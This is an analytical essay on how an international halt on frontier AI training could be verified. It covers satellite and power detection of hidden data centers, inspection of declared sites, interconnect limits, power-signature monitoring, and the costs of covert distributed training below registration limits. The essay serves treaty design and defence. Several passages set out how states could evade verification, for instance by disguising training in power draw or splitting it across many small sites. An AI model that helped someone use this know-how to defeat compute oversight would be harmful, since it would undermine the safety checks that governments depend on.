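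Suppose analysts review 50,000 large industrial buildings in one country and wrongly flag 1% of them. Checking those 500 sites would take 25 years at a limit of 20 inspections a year. If power records cleared 90% of them, checking the remaining 50 would take two and a half years. These numbers are illustrative, but a covert project that needs 100 days of training could easily finish before inspectors reached its building. Scher and colleagues also suggest sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters, of which China alone has dozens. The treaty would need either a separate program of routine visits for the smelters or a much higher inspection limit.

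Koopmanschap and Barten argue that visual and power monitoring are independent, so using both narrows the search more than either does alone. That is true for a site whose owner has not thought about detection, but less true for a disguised one, because a data center inside a working industrial plant would have both a plausible appearance and plausible power use. Multiplying the two chances of escaping detection would then overstate the chance of finding the site.

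Some data centers are hard to recognize even though nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, but one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. The group expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Until then, an analyst who identifies data centers by their cooling equipment could miss a building with enough capacity for a large training run.

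Most visual searches would miss a finished underground data center, but it would need as much power and release as much heat as one above ground, and its excavation could be visible. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use several methods to detect underground construction. Seismic sensors can also pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspected site than for searching. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising, because a training run's heavy traffic stays on the site's internal network.

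### How large a site could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100e. They think nobody could rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. From ownership records, they estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 may have no traceable owner. That is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a single site of that size would rival the world's largest data centers and be very hard to miss.

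Their range seems reasonable for today's chips. A site of 500,000 H100e would need 360 to 600 MW of IT power, and only a handful of known AI data centers have more than that. A government could hardly build one without large power lines or a dedicated power plant. A site of 100,000 H100e would need 71 to 120 MW, which is normal for heavy industry, so a state that controlled a suitable industrial plant would have some chance of hiding the site there. At 29,000 H100e, the site would need 21 to 35 MW, and the chance of hiding it looks good, at least against satellites and power records alone. A disguised site of 10,000 H100e would probably escape both.

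Remote detection gives little assurance against a single covert run of 10^26 FLOP. It gives much more assurance against a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would need the equivalent of 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days and 200 to 350 MW of power. A project could use the equivalent of 29,000 H100s instead, but the run would take almost three years, giving the other parties more time to find it.

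## Checking declared data centers and the risk of open withdrawal

If a halt let people go on using existing models, nearly all of the world's AI chips would stay at declared sites, and inspectors would have to check that the owners were running those models and not training new ones. This is easier than finding a secret site, because the inspectors can go inside. But declared sites hold far more chips than a covert project could easily collect, and a government that changes its mind about the halt can expel the inspectors.

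### What inspectors can do at once

Inspectors would start by comparing the chips at each site with the registry. On later visits they could check a random sample of serial numbers, while cameras and guarded gates kept anyone from removing chips between inspections. Nuclear arms treaties have included similar monitoring. Inspectors could also seal the racks, so that any later change to the hardware would show, and put their own meters on the power cables.

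None of this requires new technology, but it takes time to set up. The lead times below come from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which assumes strong political support.

| Measure | Lead time | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | Which chips should be at each site |
| Jointly monitored gates | Under 2 years | Whether chips leave |
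| Tamper-evident chips (seals, packaging, video) | 1–5 years | Whether anyone has altered a chip |
| Secure processor in a tamper-resistant box, added to existing chips | 1–2 years, plus about a year to produce and install | What each chip is doing |
| Equivalent security built into new AI chips | 3–5 years, plus over a year to replace most old chips | What each chip is doing |

The first two rows cover where the chips are but not how they are used. The surest way to prevent training is to switch the chips off, which a power meter can confirm. David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. They could restart once better tools were available. David is not an expert and may be a little too pessimistic, because limits on the links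 between chips could let some sites operate much sooner.

### Limiting the links between chips

A large training run usually uses many copies of the same model. Each copy processes different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange these changes, called gradients, to keep the copies identical. Copies that only answer users don't need this exchange. Inspectors could therefore divide a site into small pods, leaving the links inside each pod fast and making the links between pods very slow. Scher and Thiergart give 128 chips as an example pod size. They consider this one of the most effective options if a halt comes soon, because inspectors could enforce it with network equipment and cameras without seeing the owner's code.

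Training sends far more data over the network than answering users does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes, and a training run might exchange a set every ten seconds, which requires more than 100 gigabytes per second. In comparison, 72 chips answering users need only about 1.4 megabytes per second for the text going in and out. Over a link limited to 1 megabyte per second, sending the gradients once would take 15 days.

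They also tested the idea on two servers with two GPUs each. In their basic comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation was the inference task that came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, and it peaked at 700 kilobytes per second. A low-communication training method cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second still set off the alarm.

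The test was very small, with only four GPUs, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin admit makes the monitoring trivial to fake. A real system would need hardware that the inspectors control. Amodo Design has built a prototype of such a system, using separate networking processors. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, but only briefly and with data flowing in one direction.

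Link limits don't restrict training inside a pod. At 40% utilization, a pod of 128 H100e would need about 63 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's proposed ban begins. With Nvidia's B200 chips, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take less than four months. The limits therefore protect very well against new frontier models but rather poorly against small runs.

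Reinforcement learning is another weakness, because it consists largely of inference and needs less communication than pre-training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that the limits may fail against it and leave a full analysis to later work, but they point out that inspectors can combine the limits with other checks. For a different problem, loading models without breaking the limit, they suggest that a server the inspectors trust examine all model weights before they enter a pod. This server might also catch reinforcement learning spread over many pods, because training keeps changing the weights and the developer would have to send each new version to the other pods. That use is untested, and it would not help if all the training took place in one pod.

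### Telling training from ordinary use by power draw

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange gradients. The site's power draw therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power measurements alone could catch a determined government, which might disguise training by making it only 20% slower. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report encouraging results in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated a meter on a data center's main supply and a program that follows the rhythm of the power draw as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide training, the program caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with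 a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the training, and only one worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held at large scale, a 100-day run would take between six months and a year on the same chips.

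It is too early to rely on these figures, because the data are simulated and the simulation gave the main workload 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. A 10^26 FLOP run on 29,000 H100e would use only about 3% of the computing capacity of a million-H100e site, so the rhythm of its power use would be much harder to pick out at the main supply. Inspectors would probably need a meter for each hall or row of racks, and more meters would produce more false alarms. The one-day test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so a thousand meters would produce about one false alarm a day. That seems manageable, especially if inspectors are already on site.

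Sensors on individual chips can be more accurate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a clamp-on probe to record the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. Earlier studies trained programs on labeled examples of both training and inference. Those programs reached 97% and 98% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises they had not seen. Kimpson's program was trained only on examples of permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

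This monitoring depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity by mistake, the monitor usually raises constant false alarms, so they notice the error. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to review the code and control what runs while they record.

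Scaling up is also difficult. Kimpson used a model thousands of times smaller than today's largest ones and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips, which a large training run should cause.

### Recording traffic for later audit

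Power readings can suggest that an operator is training a model, but a record of the data entering and leaving the data center could prove what the chips did. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that sits between a data center and the outside world and computes a fingerprint of all the data that passes through. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors keep the fingerprints, so the inspectors learn no secrets and the operator cannot alter the record undetected.

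The inspectors later choose some outputs at random, and the operator must reproduce them from the stored inputs in a secure room on site. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of this approach, describes a scheme with thousands of such audits a day. Even if only one output in a thousand differed from what the operator had declared, 3,000 random audits would have a 95% chance of including at least one such output.

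Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A recorder at the outside connection is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it does not directly prevent the work. A government that planned to withdraw could keep a newly trained model inside the building until it had expelled the inspectors. Catching the training itself also requires recording the traffic between chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses such network taps as its standard way of collecting evidence. Inspectors could use that evidence to distinguish inference from training and to check that operators run only approved models.

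Company records are a weaker substitute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how they use their chips and have outside auditors check the logs. They think the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100e, a 6% error is 60,000 H100e, enough for two 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly concludes that checking only totals or the split between training and inference is not enough to rule out covert development.

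Cryptography may eventually help inspectors check declared data centers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each answer came from it. The proof doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing, so inspectors would still have to account for those.

Most of this work is about proving that chips run only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on that approach alone, because it can support a complete pause but not an agreement that allows limited training. The MIRI draft's exceptions for uses such as medicine would also need the harder checks that limited training requires.

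*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years with serious effort. Until then, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could get around most checks based on chips and networks, and whistleblowers and staff interviews are the methods closest to ready. A halt that began now would therefore have to rely on chip counts, human sources and simple link limits for its first one to three years, with many sites switched off.

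### How quickly a party could train after withdrawing

Even with perfect inspection, the other parties only learn that someone is breaking the halt. Suppose a government expels the inspectors from sites with a million H100e and starts a banned run at 40% utilization. The chips perform 10^6 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4, or about 4×10^20, FLOP per second and reach 10^27 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

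| H100e in the run | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days |
| 5 million | 14 hours | 6 days |

A million H100 equivalents is a realistic number, since Chinese companies together had about that many at the end of 2025 and Google had five times as many. The 12-month notice period in the MIRI draft would allow time for a dozen such runs.

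A real run would probably take longer. The owner would have to remove the link limits, reconnect the pods, deal with hardware faults and post-train the model. But it could prepare the code and data before anyone knew of its plans, and training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time. One to three months from expulsion to a finished model seems a reasonable guess.

Sanctions are unlikely to work that fast. The UN Security Council was exceptionally quick to impose them on Iraq, four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait more than five months later, when a US-led coalition began bombing. Refusing to sell the withdrawing country more chips would not affect a training run on chips it already had, and a ban on spare parts would take longer than a month to matter much. To stop the run, the other parties would have to cut the power, sabotage the computers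 or attack the site.

If either the United States or China withdrew, the other countries might resume their own training rather than launch a military strike. Resuming would be cheaper and less frightening, and it would end the halt. The whole arrangement could therefore collapse within weeks.

### Ways to lengthen the warning

Governments could slow a withdrawal by changing where the chips are and what state they are in. The times below are rough estimates, except the last, which comes from the MIRI team.

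| Option | Time before large-scale training could begin | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divide chips into pods with slow links | Days to weeks for rewiring | Restricts some permitted work |
| Switch chips off where they are | Hours to days | Ends the AI services they provide |
| Move chips into guarded storage | Weeks to about three months | Ends those services and requires moving millions of chips |
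| Destroy chips but keep the fabs | Depends on who controls the fabs | Destroys expensive equipment that the fabs can replace |
| Dismantle chips and fabs | A decade or more | Gives up today's AI and many other electronics |

Switching chips off makes cheating easy to see but adds almost no warning of an open withdrawal, because the owner can switch them on again. Storing the chips would give more warning, provided they were kept somewhere the owner could not quickly seize. Epoch AI assumes that new chips take about three months to go into service, but stored chips could return sooner if their old buildings still had power and cooling.

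Destroying chips achieves little if production continues. At this year's rate of about 30 million H100e, the world's factories could replace a million in 12 days. China would need more than a year at Huawei's current output, so destroying chips would restrain China much more than a country with access to TSMC. Closing the fabs without removing existing chips keeps the danger from growing but does not delay a party that already has a million H100e.

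Dispersing chips over many sites also helps if their owner cannot train one model across all of them. A single site of 100,000 H100e would need ten months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Sites in other countries would be safer still, since the owner could not simply expel the inspectors, but few governments would want to rely on data centers abroad for services their economies need.

### Whether to keep the chips running

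AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) takes that idea to its extreme. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. They restrict new algorithms but keep building chips. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one side cheats, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centers, a threat the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction."

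Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, objects that the extra chips would make a collapse much more dangerous because they would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. By the scenario's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much computing capacity in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that began in 2033 would run 25 times faster than one in 2030, and one in 2040 about 600 times faster. A process that would otherwise take a year could take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040.

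At that speed, finding a violation within a few days could be too late. Davidson also doubts that the victim would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation, but this plan needs the victim to attack even though it would lose its own data centers, chip factories and much of its industry in return. A president who hesitated for a few days might lose the chance to stop the run. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, which would mean trusting AI with a decision to start a war.

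Plan A's supporters have a serious reason for wanting more chips. In the comments on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, one of the team explains that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not, so a secret project would fall behind if legal developers advanced by using more chips instead of better algorithms. Davidson agrees that leaks are a drawback of relying on better software, and that larger models with readable reasoning may be easier to make safe, but still leans toward freezing the number of chips first. Governments could allow more chips later, but destroying existing chips would be much harder.

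For a training halt, Davidson has the better argument. Plan A needs more chips because it allows AI to keep improving, which a halt is meant to stop. The post on further work also says that a version of the plan that mainly limited chips would be easier to enforce. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

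Deciding what to do with existing chips is harder. Turning them all off would take away tools that more than a billion people use, and might make a halt so unpopular that no government would keep it. If they all kept running, the largest owners could break out of the halt in weeks. A sensible compromise would be to stop making AI chips, keep enough running in small pods to serve existing models, and store the rest under joint guard. A government that expelled the inspectors could not use the stored chips that day. The stored share could be large, since AI companies now use many of their chips for research and training.

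## Training across many small sites

A covert project that cannot hide 29,000 H100e in one building could try dividing them among many small sites. A site with 16 H100e needs only about 20 kW, so satellites would not spot it, and it is just small enough that MIRI's draft treaty would not require it to be registered. Whether such a project could succeed depends on how much the slow links between sites would hamper training.

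### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, all the copies of a model exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical home upload speed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and was trained in about 235,000 steps. Sending and receiving one set of gradients at 32 bits per number would take about eight days, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years, almost all of it spent waiting for data.

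### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training", is a method that Google researchers published in 2023. Each site starts with the same model and its own share of the training data. It then trains alone for a set number of steps, H, before it contacts the other sites:

*site's update = shared weights at the start − site's weights after H steps*

*new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average of all the updates*

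Every site then copies the new shared weights and starts the next round. In practice, the second formula also carries over part of the previous rounds' updates, which works much better than plain averaging. The sites communicate only once every H steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of H.

Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run so far, which used a variant called SparseLoCo. This method divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The site records what it left out and adds it to later updates. With 30 steps between exchanges, the total traffic is about 4,400 times lower than in ordinary training. The same reduction would cut the 5,000 years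 in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year.

Later versions reduce the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the update in pieces while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April, also lets each site work at its own speed. A central server combines the updates as soon as enough sites have sent theirs, and a site that drops out can rejoin later, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026). Google trained a 12-billion-weight model this way across four U.S. regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the paper reports an average score of 64.1% across several benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. The method also worked with two generations of chips in one run, which would suit a covert project that had to take whatever chips it could get.

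### What is lost as sites multiply

The copies drift apart while they train alone. The longer they go without contact, the less their average resembles the update that closely linked chips would have made (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026). The best measurements of the resulting loss in model quality come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of different sizes, using one to eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps, and compared the prediction error with that of ordinary training on the same amount of data.

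| Model size (weights) | Error with 2 copies | Error with 4 copies | Error with 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The loss shrinks as models grow, which makes a halt harder to maintain because the models that matter most are large. But small differences in error can take a lot of computation to make up. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase has the same proportional effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data center to train an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has tested it with anywhere near that many sites.

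Exchanging updates less often involves a similar trade-off, since it keeps the chips busier but can worsen the model. The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss in quality with 500 steps between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a much larger one when training a 1.5-billion-weight model on eight copies. Over a 100 Mbps connection, going from 100 to 500 steps raised the share of time the chips were busy from 36% to 74%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 22.7. With 16 copies and 100 steps, perplexity was 20.0 and the chips were busy only 21% of the time. These runs did not use Covenant's heavy compression, which greatly reduces the data sent in each exchange.

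### What developers have trained this way

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the standard formula of six FLOP per weight per token, its training took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training. At least 70 participants joined over ordinary internet connections during the run, though no more than 20 contributed at once. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time.

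The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in an ordinary data center on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and improvements in training data since then could be masking a loss in quality from the slow links. The run is strong evidence that distributed training works at this scale, but it gives little evidence of how much quality is lost.

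It also doesn't show that anyone can train such a model below the registration limit. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so all of them would have had to register under the MIRI draft.

No completed run since then appears to have used more computation. *Orion-100B* has more weights, 100 billion, but its developers stopped training after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 6.6×10^20 FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B. In April, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the cryptocurrency infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, described plans for a far larger model on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B. The original team had left by then. The network has since hosted Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, a 10-billion-weight model that came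 out of a competition to improve models.

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model, so the memory at the smallest site limits the model's size. Orion's developers instead split the model into 16 stages, a technique called pipeline parallelism, and each site held only one stage. They used 48 single A100 chips in five American data centers, and Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Sites this small can therefore hold a large model between them, but they must constantly pass intermediate results to each other. Orion's typical connection was around 1,000 Mbps.

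Reinforcement learning needs less communication than pre-training, so developers can spread it more widely. The developer Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate answers for training INTELLECT-2, which it trained from an existing model with 32 billion weights. A covert project could do the same with published weights. Using small sites would make the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on such training hard to enforce.

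### Epoch AI's projections

The largest distributed training runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and late 2025, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. When Epoch AI made the comparison, frontier runs were roughly 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that the developers attempting it are unlikely to match the frontier this decade because they would have to gather a huge number of chips. It thinks today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a 2×10^25 FLOP run in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion worth of equipment,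 and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

This forecast is only partly relevant to a halt. If frontier training stopped, distributed projects growing at 20× a year could close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over two years. But they recruit participants in public, and a government enforcing a halt could presumably shut most of them down. A state that already has tens of thousands of chips does not need to recruit in public or worry about a government shutting it down. Such a state, or a rich company, would instead have to consider the cost of training in secret.

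### Rahman's simulation of sites below the registration limit

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this question. Rahman works at MIRI and was testing the institute's own proposal. The paper simulates a well-funded developer that keeps every site at or below 16 H100e, with 100 Mbps connections, while the authorities actively look for the sites. The simulation covers only pre-training because that stage is the hardest to distribute.

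Each run can last up to 740 days. This limit comes from the idea that a very long run is pointless if someone can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first:

*longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending)*

At today's growth rates, expressed as continuous rates, the longest training run worth doing lasts about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a halt would slow annual growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which would raise that limit to 740 days. An effective halt therefore makes slow, secret runs more worthwhile.

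The simulation multiplies the FLOP that the chips perform by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1. The result is the amount of ordinary training in one data center that would do the same job:

*equivalent FLOP = FLOP performed × efficiency factor*

The efficiency factor is the product of what remains after each of several losses. Sites lose 2% to 10% of their compute's value by training independently between exchanges of updates, and about 1% by compressing the updates. Averaging many copies of the model usually causes the largest loss, and can leave 15% to 90% of the value. Splitting a model between sites causes a further loss. At an overall factor of 0.37, the chips have to perform 2.7×10^25 FLOP to match 10^25 FLOP in a data center.

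| Equivalent FLOP | Sites | Total chips | Efficiency factor | FLOP adjusted for model quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | 0.37 | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8×10^25 | 625 | 31,250 | 0.15 | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 | 0.39 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The first and last rows assume H100s, and the middle two assume other Nvidia chips. The first row's adjusted figure is above 10^24 because the row slightly overshoots its target.

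#### Why the cost climbs so steeply

Increasing training compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP multiplies the cost by 19, and increasing it from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the cost by more than 120. This is partly because each extra copy of the model adds less than the one before. At 625 sites, the efficiency factor has fallen to 0.15.

Beyond that point the cheapest option is to split each copy of the model between two sites. The efficiency factor rises back to 0.39, but it doesn't count the time chips spend idle. Rahman's figures imply that the 75,296 H100s would do useful work at less than 3% of their rated speed, compared with 40% in the smaller configurations. This is presumably because the chips would be waiting for each other's results over slow connections. The run would take two years and use about 19 times as many chip-days as the 100-day version in one data center.

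#### Why the models are worse than the totals suggest

For any amount of computation, there is a best balance between a model's size and the amount of training data, called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model. Small sites can't hold a large model, so a distributed project has to use its extra computation to train an undersized model on more data. In the 10^26 FLOP case, the model trains on 51 times the optimal amount of data. It performs about as well as one that a data center could train with 2.1×10^25 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.

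This adjustment is a little harsh. Developers often overtrain models on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and Rahman considers the adjusted figures too pessimistic when the overtraining is modest. But a factor of 51 is large. A project of that size might also run out of text, since Rahman's simulation assumes more fresh data than developers have so far collected from the open web.

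#### How far the simulation goes beyond the experiments

Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies. The simulation extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided a check after Rahman had built the first version. It compressed its updates far more than the simulation had assumed, with little loss of quality, so Rahman raised the simulation's compression setting. But Covenant-72B also had few copies, at most 20, and used 1/200 as much computation as the simulated case that needs the most.

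The results are therefore not equally reliable. The 10^24 FLOP result looks solid and barely depends on distributed training, because it involves two sites of 16 H100s running for up to two years. It mostly shows how close the registration limit is to the training limit. The 10^25 FLOP run needs 34 copies, not many more than Covenant had. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives a penalty of about 2× for that many copies, somewhat lower than Rahman's 2.7×. The $3.8 billion figure is much less certain. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP, and quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by about half under cautious assumptions about splitting a model into eight stages. But with faster connections of 1,000 Mbps, the 10^25 FLOP run costs $13 million instead of $31 million, and Orion's speed on similar connections suggests that the largest runs could also get cheaper.

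For a halt that lasts many years, the $31 million result may matter most. If algorithmic progress continued at 3× a year, a 10^25 FLOP run would match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs after about two years. At the 50% a year that Rahman assumes during a halt, matching it would take almost six years. Slowing research would therefore add several years of protection against projects that a small company could afford.

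### Countermeasures

Rahman rates six possible responses by how well they would work against private groups and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
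| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

#### The memory limit

MIRI's draft originally defined a cluster by its computing speed alone, which left a gap because older chips such as the A100 have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s count as just under 16 H100e but hold 4,000 GB, three times as much as 16 H100s, so their owner could train a larger model without registering. MIRI has since closed the gap by adding a limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory per cluster. Ordinary research workstations and single eight-chip H100 servers are well below that limit.

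Rahman estimates that the change reduces the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A covert project would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post that preceded the paper, says the cost nearly doubles. The post refers to "frontier-scale" models without giving a FLOP count, so the two figures may describe runs of different sizes, and the paper's 50% figure is safer to use.

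Either way, the extra money would not stop a state or a large company. The extra sites matter more, since each needs equipment, visits from technicians and people who keep quiet. The limit also does not affect the simulation's cheapest configurations for reaching 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Both use sites of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory and so remain legal without registration. To make those runs harder, MIRI would have to lower the limit.

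#### Chip tracking and inspections

A registry works better against distributed training than against a single hidden site, because distributed training wastes computation and so needs more chips. In the simulation, a 10^26 FLOP run needs 75,000 missing H100s when distributed, compared with 29,000 at a single site, though 75,000 is still only about 0.15% of the world's likely stock at the end of 2026. Rahman thinks that financial investigators would also easily notice a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on undeclared chips, but a government buying through its own agencies would be harder to catch.

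Inspectors could not visit thousands of small sites one by one. The United States and Russia carried out 18 nuclear inspections a year under their last arms treaty, and the MIRI draft allows 20 in each country. But finding one site could expose a whole network, since its equipment and staff may lead inspectors to the others. Closing a single site would not stop the training, because methods like Decoupled DiLoCo continue without it. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

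#### Why bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring are weak

Capping connection speeds at 10 Mbps would raise the hardware cost of a distributed 10^25 FLOP training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American connection already downloads at 310 Mbps and uploads at 57 Mbps, so a government would have to slow down the whole country's internet to enforce the cap, because it could not check every customer who paid for a faster connection.

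Monitoring internet traffic costs little but is unlikely to reveal much. Most traffic is encrypted, so the authorities could see how much data a site sends but not what it is. Each site in the simulation can run on less than 40 Mbps, which is unremarkable even for a household. Rahman says that more research might produce a way to detect training from traffic, but that the problem seems to favor the evader.

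Neither objection applies inside declared data centers, where inspectors control the cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbps) between pods, slightly below the slowest connection Rahman simulated. A pod of 128 H100e has far more memory and speed than one of Rahman's sites, so the $2.8 billion figure does not apply directly, but it suggests that such limits would greatly slow a large run even if the operator used the latest low-communication methods.

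### Fewer, larger sites

Splitting training across thousands of tiny sites to avoid registration is expensive, and Rahman notes that costs rise much less steeply if the sites can be larger. A state that can keep chips out of the registry can use sites larger than 16 H100e, as long as each stays below the size that satellites and power records can reveal. That size is around 10 MW, or some 8,000 H100e with the mix of chips at Google's Omaha site.

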